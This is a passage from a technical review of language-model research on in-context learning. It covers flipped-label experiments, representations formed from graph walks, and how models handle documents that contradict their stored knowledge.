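A model completes the last line with "negative" if it follows the examples and "positive" if it follows its training. Researchers often score the answers against the ordinary labels. If the two labels are equally common, a confused model that guesses would score about 50%, and a model that ignores the examples might score 90%. To score 10%, a model has to detect the sentiment of nearly every review and give the opposite label. Accuracy well below 50% is therefore evidence that the model follows the new rule.

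Most real redefinitions change fewer labels. If a new definition of "urgent" affects 10% of messages, a model that ignores the definition can still be right about the other 90%. The company would have to score the affected messages separately to notice the problem.

### Random labels barely hurt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, questioned whether models use the labels in examples at all. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained 16 examples, labeled either correctly or at random. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, and the models still did better than with no examples.

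Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually reduced it by 3 to 16 points. With the standard method of scoring answers, replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

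Random labels contain no consistent rule, so this result can't show whether a model would follow a new rule. But Min and colleagues also tried labelling every example wrongly, which amounts to a flipped-label test when there are only two labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than without examples. On multiple-choice tasks, it kept 97% of the improvement from correctly labelled examples. The model evidently still relied mostly on its training.

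### Do only large models follow flipped labels?

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran flipped-label tests on several families of models, with 16 examples per label. Averaged over six two-label tasks, the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 matched the ordinary labels 90.3% of the time with correct examples and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels about 77% of the time. Small models' accuracy against the ordinary labels changed little when the examples were flipped, and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a learned category as they grow.

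The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than this suggests. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion weights, had a score that fell only to chance, and Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller ones. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models. Google's PaLM models differ only in size, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size. Their lowest score was 31%.

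Training mattered as well as size. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training to follow instructions, never fell clearly below chance. Yet it did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the extra training had not damaged its general ability to learn from examples. The training seems to have strengthened the ordinary meanings of the labels. Not all such training has this effect, because text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family of instruction-following models.

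Later studies support a trend with model size but not a sharp threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped labels affected larger models more, in both base and chat versions. It describes this as greater sensitivity to noise, which would be a drawback when the flipped labels are mistakes. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights could learn flipped labels on some tasks.

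Small models can also be very sensitive to the examples' labels when they are all the same. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion weights on classifying descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models classified at most 12% of dogs correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels.

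This doesn't show that the models had learned a new meaning of "cat", since the examples also fit a rule of always answering "cat". The probability of "dog" stayed below 0.2% even when Liu used five different nonsense words as labels, so the models seem to have treated the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers. A company that gives examples of only its redefined category might therefore make the model apply that label to everything.

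### A new task and a lasting preference

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with parts of both earlier accounts. They tested open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. They also measured log-likelihood, here the average logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct label.

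Accuracy counts only whether the correct label has the highest probability, while log-likelihood also depends on how high that probability is. The two measures can rank the same models differently, as in this hypothetical test on ten reviews with two possible labels:

| Model | Probability given to the correct label | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% on all ten reviews | 100% | −0.60 |
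| B | 95% on nine reviews, 40% on one | 90% | −0.14 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but model B has the better log-likelihood because it usually gives the right answer a much higher probability. A is the better choice for an application that uses only the top label, but an application that sends uncertain cases to a person would send every review if it used A. A small change in the prompt could also reverse A's answers.

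When Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test, log-likelihood fell on all nine tasks for LLaMA-2-70B, their largest model. On the sentiment task it fell by 0.51, so the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell by about 40%. They think Min and colleagues saw little effect because they measured only accuracy, stopped at 16 examples, tested mostly smaller models and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

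Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a new category from examples in the prompt. They used private messages that two of them had exchanged, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. The messages had never been public, so the model could not have learned the two writing styles in training. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and their accuracy rose with more examples. This is good evidence that they learned from the labels, but they had no previously learned category to override.

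The flipped-label test adds that conflict. Kossen and colleagues scored answers against the flipped labels, so high accuracy means that the model followed the examples. The models did significantly better than chance, including some much smaller than those Wei and colleagues had considered necessary. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. For LLaMA-2-70B, entropy was higher with flipped labels on all nine tasks, by 0.10 to 1.00.

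The gap stopped closing as the examples increased, and it remained when the prompt was full. Kossen and colleagues concluded that the models could not fully overcome their pretraining preferences. The Bayesian account predicts that consistent evidence should eventually outweigh any prior above zero, so a permanent plateau would count against it. But the prompts could hold only a limited number of examples, so the experiment can't show what would happen with more.

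Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when the prompt had few examples but not when it had many. The models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, and they learned to call positive reviews "A" and negative ones "B" as easily as the reverse. A company might therefore do better to give a redefined category a new name than to reuse "urgent", though it would lose any help the old word's meaning gave the model.

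The order of the examples also mattered. When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models tended to follow whichever kind came last. If old examples have to stay in a prompt, putting the new ones after them seems best.

### Interference that accuracy can miss

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, found that a similar preference remained when the prompt stated a new definition instead of giving examples. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the log-probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", which fits the ordinary meaning. A control prompt gave the same definition to "class", a word with no strong connection to either answer.

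Gemma-2-2B-Instruct assigned "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital" in the control, but only about 3,000 times when the defined word was "doctor" (log-probability differences of 16.78 and 8.03). The ordinary meaning of "doctor" still had an effect, but in this example it was far too small to change the answer, so accuracy would be the same in both cases.

Wang found interference on average in all 11 models tested, which had up to 9 billion weights. It was generally stronger when the model had more strongly preferred the ordinary answer before the redefinition. After adjusting for other differences, Wang found less interference in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuning result contrasts with Flan-PaLM's difficulty with flipped labels, possibly because a stated definition is itself an instruction.

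### Do hundreds of examples remove the plateau?

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so researchers can test whether the plateau is permanent. Agarwal and colleagues studied such prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), but later papers cite their work for different conclusions. Liu cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome biases. Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples.

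Both summaries could be right if the benefit depends on the model. To remove the plateau, models would have to become as certain about flipped labels as about ordinary ones, and neither summary reports whether they did. Hundreds of examples may therefore make an override more likely, but the summaries don't show that the examples remove the remaining preference.

Another task from Agarwal and colleagues' study shows how much the benefit of more examples can vary. A model receives a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to output "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. When Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences right with 100 examples. The smaller Gemma-2 27B struggled to reach 2% even with 300. No familiar label meaning conflicted with the task, so a failure with many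 examples doesn't always come from a pretraining preference.

### Can small models flip their labels?

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight examples, and concluded that small models can't flip their labels. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

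The accuracy figures from the same experiment are more informative. The table gives accuracy on a sentiment task against the ordinary labels, so a score below 50% means the model mostly followed the flipped labels.

| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
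| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight examples, the base Llama model followed the flipped labels about 63% of the time, which contradicts the claim that no small model can. The override was far from complete, since the same model scored 91.9% with eight correctly labelled examples. Accuracy was still falling in every row when the test stopped, and Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for a two-label task. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began by instructing the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which supports the ordinary meaning of the labels.

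Results with more than two labels support Krishna Kumar's view better. In a test with four news topics, the examples replaced each topic's label with another topic's, following a fixed pattern. These examples disrupted the old categories without teaching the instruction-tuned Llama model the new ones. Its accuracy against the original labels was 85.6% with eight ordinary examples and 43.9% with eight relabelled ones. But only 20.8% of its answers followed the new pattern, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and about 35% matched neither the old label nor the new one.

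### Training models to use the examples

One remedy is to train a model on prompts that it can't answer from the ordinary meanings of labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) took examples from 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. They trained three sizes of Flan-PaLM, and a variant of one of them, on these prompts. If a prompt labels some reviews "foo" and others "bar", the model has to work out from the examples what each label means.

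Symbol tuning also made the models follow flipped labels more often in tests, although the tuning prompts had contained no flipped labels. The share of answers that followed the flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 points in the one with 62 billion and 34.0 points in the one with 540 billion. Averaged across datasets, the results were still not significantly better than chance, though the models clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets. Symbol tuning seems mainly to have restored an ability that PaLM had before instruction tuning. On ordinary prompts with instructions and familiar labels, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% but slightly improved the larger models' accuracy.

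Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned models for one task at a time, using prompts that already contained several examples of the task, then supplied examples again when the model was in use. In their flipped-label test, Gemma-2 27B had to answer "No" if a list of walking directions led back to the starting point and "Yes" if it didn't. Examples in the prompt without fine-tuning worked very poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better, and their combined method did especially well. Adding an instruction that all answers were flipped improved both kinds of fine-tuning further.

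This result comes from one task and one model, so it doesn't show how reliably the combined method overrides learned categories. The method also requires labelled data and new training for each task. Symbol tuning happens once, before anyone knows which category will change, but afterwards models still used the old and new labels about equally often on average. Repeated fine-tuning may be impractical for a category that changes every few months, even if it gives higher accuracy.

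### Whether the results apply to current models

Searches of preprints found no flipped-label test of a leading language model from 2026, so the older results may not describe current models. Kossen and colleagues also did not test models trained on human preferences. The results for Flan-PaLM and Wang's models suggest that training after pretraining can strengthen or weaken the influence of familiar meanings.

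*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) includes a small demonstration with somewhat newer models than those in the 2023 studies. The prompt contained two examples, "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7", followed by the problem 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5. Two clear examples can therefore sometimes override a very familiar meaning. But this was a single arithmetic question, and its pattern is easier to identify than a new boundary between urgent and non-urgent messages.

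The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns models that process images and text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) examines cases where a model gives the answer its training favours even though the image contradicts it. Examples in the prompt can help the model answer from the image. However, the correct answer is visible in the image, so the examples only have to make the model use what it can already detect. With a redefined category, the model must also learn a new rule.

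## Does the prompt change the representation, and can the model use the change?

A model that follows flipped labels may have changed how it represents the words in the prompt, or it may have changed only its answer. Accuracy alone can't show which happened. To test for a change in representation, researchers have used prompts that give familiar words new relations to one another, then compared the words' activations.

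### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task called graph tracing. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a neighbour above, below, left or right. The prompt lists the words in the order visited and never mentions a grid. The model has to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counts as correct.

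They tested mainly Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At a given layer, they averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances. Each average contains 4,096 numbers, so they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages differ most. Plotting the words along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map.

After a walk of 1,400 words, the map at layer 26 resembled the grid, with neighbouring words close together. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruits. At layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring, and this separation was clearer with longer prompts. The words' usual meanings therefore still shaped the early layers, while the prompt had more influence on the later ones.

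Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours. As the prompt got longer, accuracy rose slowly and then much faster. The faster rise began at longer prompt lengths for larger grids. Four other Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, gave similar results.

### Dirichlet energy

A flat map leaves out most of the activations, so Park and colleagues also measured how close linked words were in all dimensions. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

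energy = Σ over linked pairs (distance between the two words' activations)².

For example, suppose three words form a line, A–B–C, and each has a single activation. If the activations are 0 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, the energy is (0 − 4)² + (4 − 1)² = 25. If they are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The second arrangement fits the line better because linked words have closer activations.

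But low energy doesn't always mean a good fit. Dividing the first three positions by 10 cuts the energy from 25 to 0.25 without changing the arrangement. If all the words had identical activations, the energy would be zero and the map would show nothing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the energy by the total squared distance between all pairs of words, linked or not. This gives 25/26, or 0.96, for the first arrangement at any scale, and 2/6, or 0.33, for the second.

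In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions. The timing fits that account but doesn't show that one change caused the other.

In a preliminary causal test, they also shifted the last word's activations along the two main components to match another word's average position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid and 61% on the ring, compared with 17% and 20% without the shift. The components clearly influence the answer. But a word's position along these components also identifies the word, so the shift may have made the model process "apple" as "sand" and continue as it would after "sand". The model could do this without using the layout of the whole grid.

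### Rearranging the days of the week

Earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in their usual order. A prompt that rearranges the days must therefore override a strong arrangement from training, which is not the case for unrelated words. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new ring that linked days not normally next to each other, and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it.

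At layer 21, the first two components still showed the usual weekly circle. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell as the prompt grew. Yet the model's answers changed. At first it predicted days according to the normal week, but it soon did so less often, and with enough pairs it followed the new order.

This is the graph experiment closest to a redefined category. It suggests that a prompt can add a new arrangement without removing the old one, and that the new one can determine the answer even though it is weaker. The components are ordered by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much the readout relies on them, so someone who inspected only the first two would wrongly conclude that the prompt had failed. If the old arrangement still has a small effect on the output, that might help explain why Kossen and colleagues' models stayed less certain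 with flipped labels, although the weekday experiment did not test this.

### A possible by-product of copying

A model can predict the next step of a walk without a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This is always a valid answer, because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours.

Transformers can do this with an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activations of the word after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

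In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Arditi reproduced the grid result in Llama and then switched off selected heads. With all 1,024 heads on, accuracy was about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. It fell to about 0.60 without the four strongest induction heads and 0.40 without the top 32. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 0.85.

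The map still resembled a grid without the induction heads, even though the model predicted badly without them, but it lost its shape without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that the previous-token heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. A word's activations, averaged over many appearances, then include a share from each of its neighbours.

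The three-word line shows why this could produce a map. Suppose A, B and C start at 0, 4 and 1, and each adds the average of its neighbours' starting positions. A moves to 0 + 4 = 4, B to 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and C to 1 + 4 = 5. The words are now evenly spaced in the right order, and the normalised energy has fallen from 0.96 to 0.33, although the calculation never identified the line as a whole. Arditi applied one such step to 16 random lists of numbers and got a clear four-by-four grid.

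Arditi acknowledges that this model is a simplification, because real attention heads transform information before adding it, and that it doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the prompt even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the map was only a by-product by removing the components that contained it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing random components had no effect. Removing only the 32 most important copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the map's components as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. The map therefore seems to contribute to accuracy. However, this was a small replication on a personal blog, with one arrangement of words, and removing the components may also have made it harder for the model to recognise the current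 word.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama prompts that mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring. When both graphs used the same 16 words, the activations contained both arrangements in separate components. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two, but it might also produce both patterns if words absorb a little from their neighbours in each graph. Their energy measure also gives little support. A better fit should lower it, but it was slightly higher on long ring prompts than on short ones (0.828 against 0.785).

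Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions are more informative. Patching activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, even for links that never occurred in the ring prompt. But those links may have occurred in the grid prompt, so the patch could have carried over a copied answer. In a stricter test, they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts. This recovered about 45% of the preference for the grid, while two control directions had almost no effect. It worked less well for links that had not appeared in the prompt. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph, which fits the results better than either explanation alone, at least for this one model.

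### When the model has to wait before answering

A representation is inert if researchers can decode it from a model's activations but the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. Even if the map helps Llama continue a walk, it might be inert when Llama needs it for a different task.

Lepori and colleagues tested this with four open chat models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line. They first confirmed that the activations came to reflect each arrangement, although in some cases the fit later worsened as the prompt grew.

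Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the end of the walk from the answer. The models reliably chose valid neighbours in the first condition but struggled in the second.

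By the measures Lepori and colleagues used, the representations fitted the arrangement about equally well in both conditions, and any small difference favoured the user's message. This suggests that the representations did not cause the failure. Giving all the models 1,500 words or pairs of context didn't help either.

Copying might explain the gap. When the walk continues without a break, the model has just processed one of its words and can retrieve what followed that word before. After the formatting tokens, the model first has to find the last word of the walk again. If the model is copying, the map might look the same in both conditions because it contributed little to the correct answers.

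### Applying a rule to the new map

In the second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, the prompt contains a walk followed by up to ten word pairs that illustrate a rule relating positions on the grid. If "city" is directly above "lamp" and "lamp" is directly above "wing", a rule of two steps down pairs "city" with "wing". The model must then apply the rule to a word that was not among the examples.

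Because the words have no relevant connection outside the prompt, the model can only infer the rule from their positions. A two-step rule also prevents simple copying, since the walk never moves directly from "city" to "wing". A one-step rule allows copying, and a program that picked randomly among the neighbours it had seen would score about 53% on lines and 32% on grids.

All four models did poorly. Their best results were about 40% on the 16-word grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, that is only slightly better than choosing a random neighbour, but for two-step rules it is well above the roughly 7% expected from guessing among the other 15 words. The models may therefore have made some use of the grid on two-step rules, even though Lepori and colleagues describe the representations overall as largely inert.

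To check whether the models could learn the rule, the researchers replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so the models could often learn the rule once they had the positions. However, this control also makes the task easier in another way, because a model can compare written coordinates directly without extracting them from its activations.

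The models might also have failed to connect the examples to the walk. In one group of prompts, Lepori and colleagues put three complete demonstrations, each with a walk and three examples of the rule, before the final question, but performance remained poor.

They then measured the words' activations inside the examples and found higher normalised energy than in the walk, so the words reflected the grid less accurately where the model needed it. This would be expected if each word's activation mixes with the previous word's, because the previous token in a list of examples is no longer a random grid neighbour. "Inert" may therefore cover two different problems. The model may fail to use a map that is present, or the map may be strong only while the walk continues.

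The explicit control suggests that, as a precaution, a redefined category should be described in writing. A model's activations may show signs of a new pattern that the model still can't apply to a different task, whereas a written description may be enough. However, Lepori and colleagues' rules concern positions on a grid, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for a category such as urgent messages.

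### Reasoning models on lines and grids

Models that write out intermediate reasoning could also solve the problem by listing each word's neighbours and reconstructing the grid from the list. Lepori and colleagues therefore gave the rule test to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 1,500-word walks for grids and 1,500 pairs for lines.

Some of them did markedly better than the open models on lines, with both one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. This isn't surprising, since a word can have four neighbours on a grid but at most two on a line, and the model must work out which of the grid's links run in the same direction.

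Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a grid walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. The grader accepted that answer even if the model could not place the words correctly, so complete reconstructions must have been less common. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule concerned positions improved their accuracy, but they still made errors.

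More written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse when the researchers limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Flash sometimes did better with none. All the models except Flash were good at predicting the next word of a walk from a user's message, so not all models share the open models' difficulty with delayed answers.

Lepori and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so they could not check whether the activations contained an unused map. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

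*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports, by contrast, that examples in the prompt can lead models to use the new representation. It adapts the same task to fruit names and walks of only 48 to 80 steps. Lepori and colleagues' prompts also contained examples, so the presence of examples alone can't explain the different conclusions. The choice of models or the design of the graphs may matter.

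### Other ways context alters geometry

Graph walks are unusual prompts, so their effects may not carry over to labelled examples. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 27B. It treated a passage as a path through activation space, with one step per token, and measured the angle between successive steps. A straighter path may make the next token easier to predict, because the model can continue in the same direction.

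On walks over a 36-word grid, paths in the middle layers became straighter as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model's preference for valid neighbours increased. In a harder version, each of 16 grid positions could produce any of four related words. The researchers left out some word pairs that the grid allowed, but the model still favoured them over invalid pairs, which copying exact pairs can't explain. However, the four words at each position belonged to a familiar category, such as animals or food, so the model may have inferred the missing pairs from meanings it learned in training.

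When Gemma instead received separate questions and answers about countries and their capitals, the path became straighter in the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not in the answer itself, even when the model was correct. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning has no single geometric signature. They didn't intervene on the activations, so it isn't clear whether straighter paths cause better predictions in the walks. The question-and-answer results are probably more relevant to a company that supplies labelled messages.

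Context also changes the representations of some words more than others. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in prompts that drew attention to their category, their typical situations or other aspects, and compared the activations with those from a neutral prompt. The activations changed less for words with many close neighbours in meaning, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models they report in detail. A prompt might therefore have less effect on the representation of a word such as "urgent", which has many near-synonyms. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlations are weak and none of the prompts gave a word a new meaning.

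### Facts stated in the prompt

Some representations that form from a prompt do affect the model's output. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied prompts containing a list of simple facts, such as what Alice eats and what Bob eats, followed by a question about one of them. The activations at the end of the question encoded the relevant fact's position in the list rather than the name in the question.

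To test whether the models used this information, Zhou averaged the change in activations when the question switched from asking about the fact at one position to the fact at another, for example from the first to the second. He then added that change to questions about new lists with different names and foods. In lists of four facts, this made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the fact at the chosen position in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never did.

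Here, unlike in the grid tests, the prompt stated each fact directly and the model only had to find the right one. The first fact was still the easiest to find, and later positions were easier to confuse because their representations were closer together.

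## When a document contradicts the model's memory, which wins?

Zhou's lists of who eats what contained nothing a model could have learned in training, so the prompt couldn't contradict a stored answer. Retrieved documents can, because people often use retrieval to replace an outdated answer. In such a knowledge conflict, the model should follow the document if the fact has changed and keep its own answer if the document is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

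### How researchers create a conflict

Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that their seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. When Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, models adopted that answer about 96% of the time.

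Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how coherent the passages are. Suppose a passage about a film's director also mentions his birthplace and earlier films. If only the name is changed, those details still point to the real director. A passage written to fit the wrong name contains no such clues. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not compare the two kinds of passage on the same questions. The two studies are also three years apart and used different models.

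*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) alters facts in documents by varying amounts. Such a test might change a drug dose from 20 milligrams to 25, 60 or 2,000 and record when the model stops using the document's figure. According to *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), ClashEval relates a model's reliance on the document to the size of the change and to the model's confidence in its own answer. It also covers cases where a correct document contradicts a wrong stored answer.

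Researchers invent the new answer in these designs, but *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) uses real changes. Its Temporal Wiki test takes dated facts from TempLAMA and pairs each question with old versions of the subject's Wikipedia page. For "What team did LeBron James play for in 2014?", the closest version dates from January 2015, while the latest version may also mention teams he joined afterwards. The other test, Unified Clark, joins all the dated news articles about one subject and asks for a complete list, such as every team a player has belonged to. Models must answer from the articles alone, so the conflicts are between parts of the prompt.

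The training data of newer models soon includes any fixed set of real changes, so Lai and Huang made FutureBench renewable. It contains 3,629 questions about events dated between January 2020 and April 2026. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer and one that leaves the question open. Lai and Huang first ask each model the questions without a passage, to find out which ones it can answer from memory. When a new model appears, they can repeat this check and reuse the same passages, or add questions about later events.

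### Accepting a falsehood and accepting an update

Overall accuracy can hide which kind of error a model makes. Consider a test with 100 questions where the document correctly updates the model's stored answer and 100 where the document is wrong and the stored answer is right. A model that always follows the document gets 100 of the 200 right but accepts every false claim. A model that never follows it also gets 100 right but misses every update. The overall rate of following the document is also hard to interpret on its own, because 95% would be excellent if all the documents were right and alarming if they were all wrong.

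Temporal Wiki separates the questions a model could already answer from those it could not. The table shows the results when Özer and Yıldız supplied the closest version of the whole page. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Correct without the page | Of those, still correct with it | Of the rest, corrected by it | Correct overall with the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 83% | 65% | 76% |
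| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 85% | 69% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 80% | 70% | 74% |

The page helped all three models overall, but they also got wrong 15% to 20% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. With the latest version of the page, that share was 22% to 24%. The closest page supported the correct answer, so these errors are not cases of a false document overriding a correct memory. The models more likely picked a fact from the wrong year. Özer and Yıldız do not report how many questions they used, so the small differences between models may be due to chance.

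### When the passage is false

In their standard instruction, Lai and Huang warned models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed if the passage contradicted it. The table covers 1,827 questions about events before the models' knowledge cutoffs. A "known" answer is one the model gave correctly without a passage.

| Model | Adopted the false answer, known | Adopted the false answer, not known | Correct with a true passage |
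|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74% | 94% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 93% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 76% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 54% | 86% |

Three of the five models gave up most of their correct answers despite the warning. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted false passages much better and also had the highest accuracy with true ones, so a model can resist false passages and still use true ones. On 1,802 questions about events after the cutoffs, few of which the models could answer from memory, six models adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers. This is less surprising, because a model without its own answer has little basis for rejecting a plausible one.

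Telling the models to check the passage gave worse results on the older events. Lai and Huang instructed them to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use it as the primary basis for the answer. With this instruction, o4-mini adopted false answers 87% of the time, up from 34%, and GPT-5.1 did so 75% of the time, up from 43%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly with either passage under the standard instruction, but under the checking instruction it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

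Telling models to prefer the passage seems to have done more harm than asking them for a check. On 902 recent questions, an instruction to prefer the passage, with no request for a check, raised adoption to about 97% in all five models. Adoption was 2 to 18 percentage points lower with the checking instruction. The instructions also differed in other wording, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

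Lai and Huang then warned models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge. On older questions whose answers the models knew, adoption of the passage's false answers fell from 63% to 30% in DeepSeek-V3 and from 33% to 13% in GPT-5.1. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in all five models.

This instruction would be risky for a model whose knowledge is out of date. FutureBench mostly asks about dated events, such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and those answers don't change. If the question is who holds the post now, the same instruction could lead the model to reject a document that has the current answer. The stable accuracy on true passages therefore may not carry over to facts that have changed.

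### Well-known facts are harder to override

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. Monthly Wikipedia views of each question's subject served as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in training. The 150 least-viewed subjects had up to 373 views, and the 150 most-viewed had at least 2,893.

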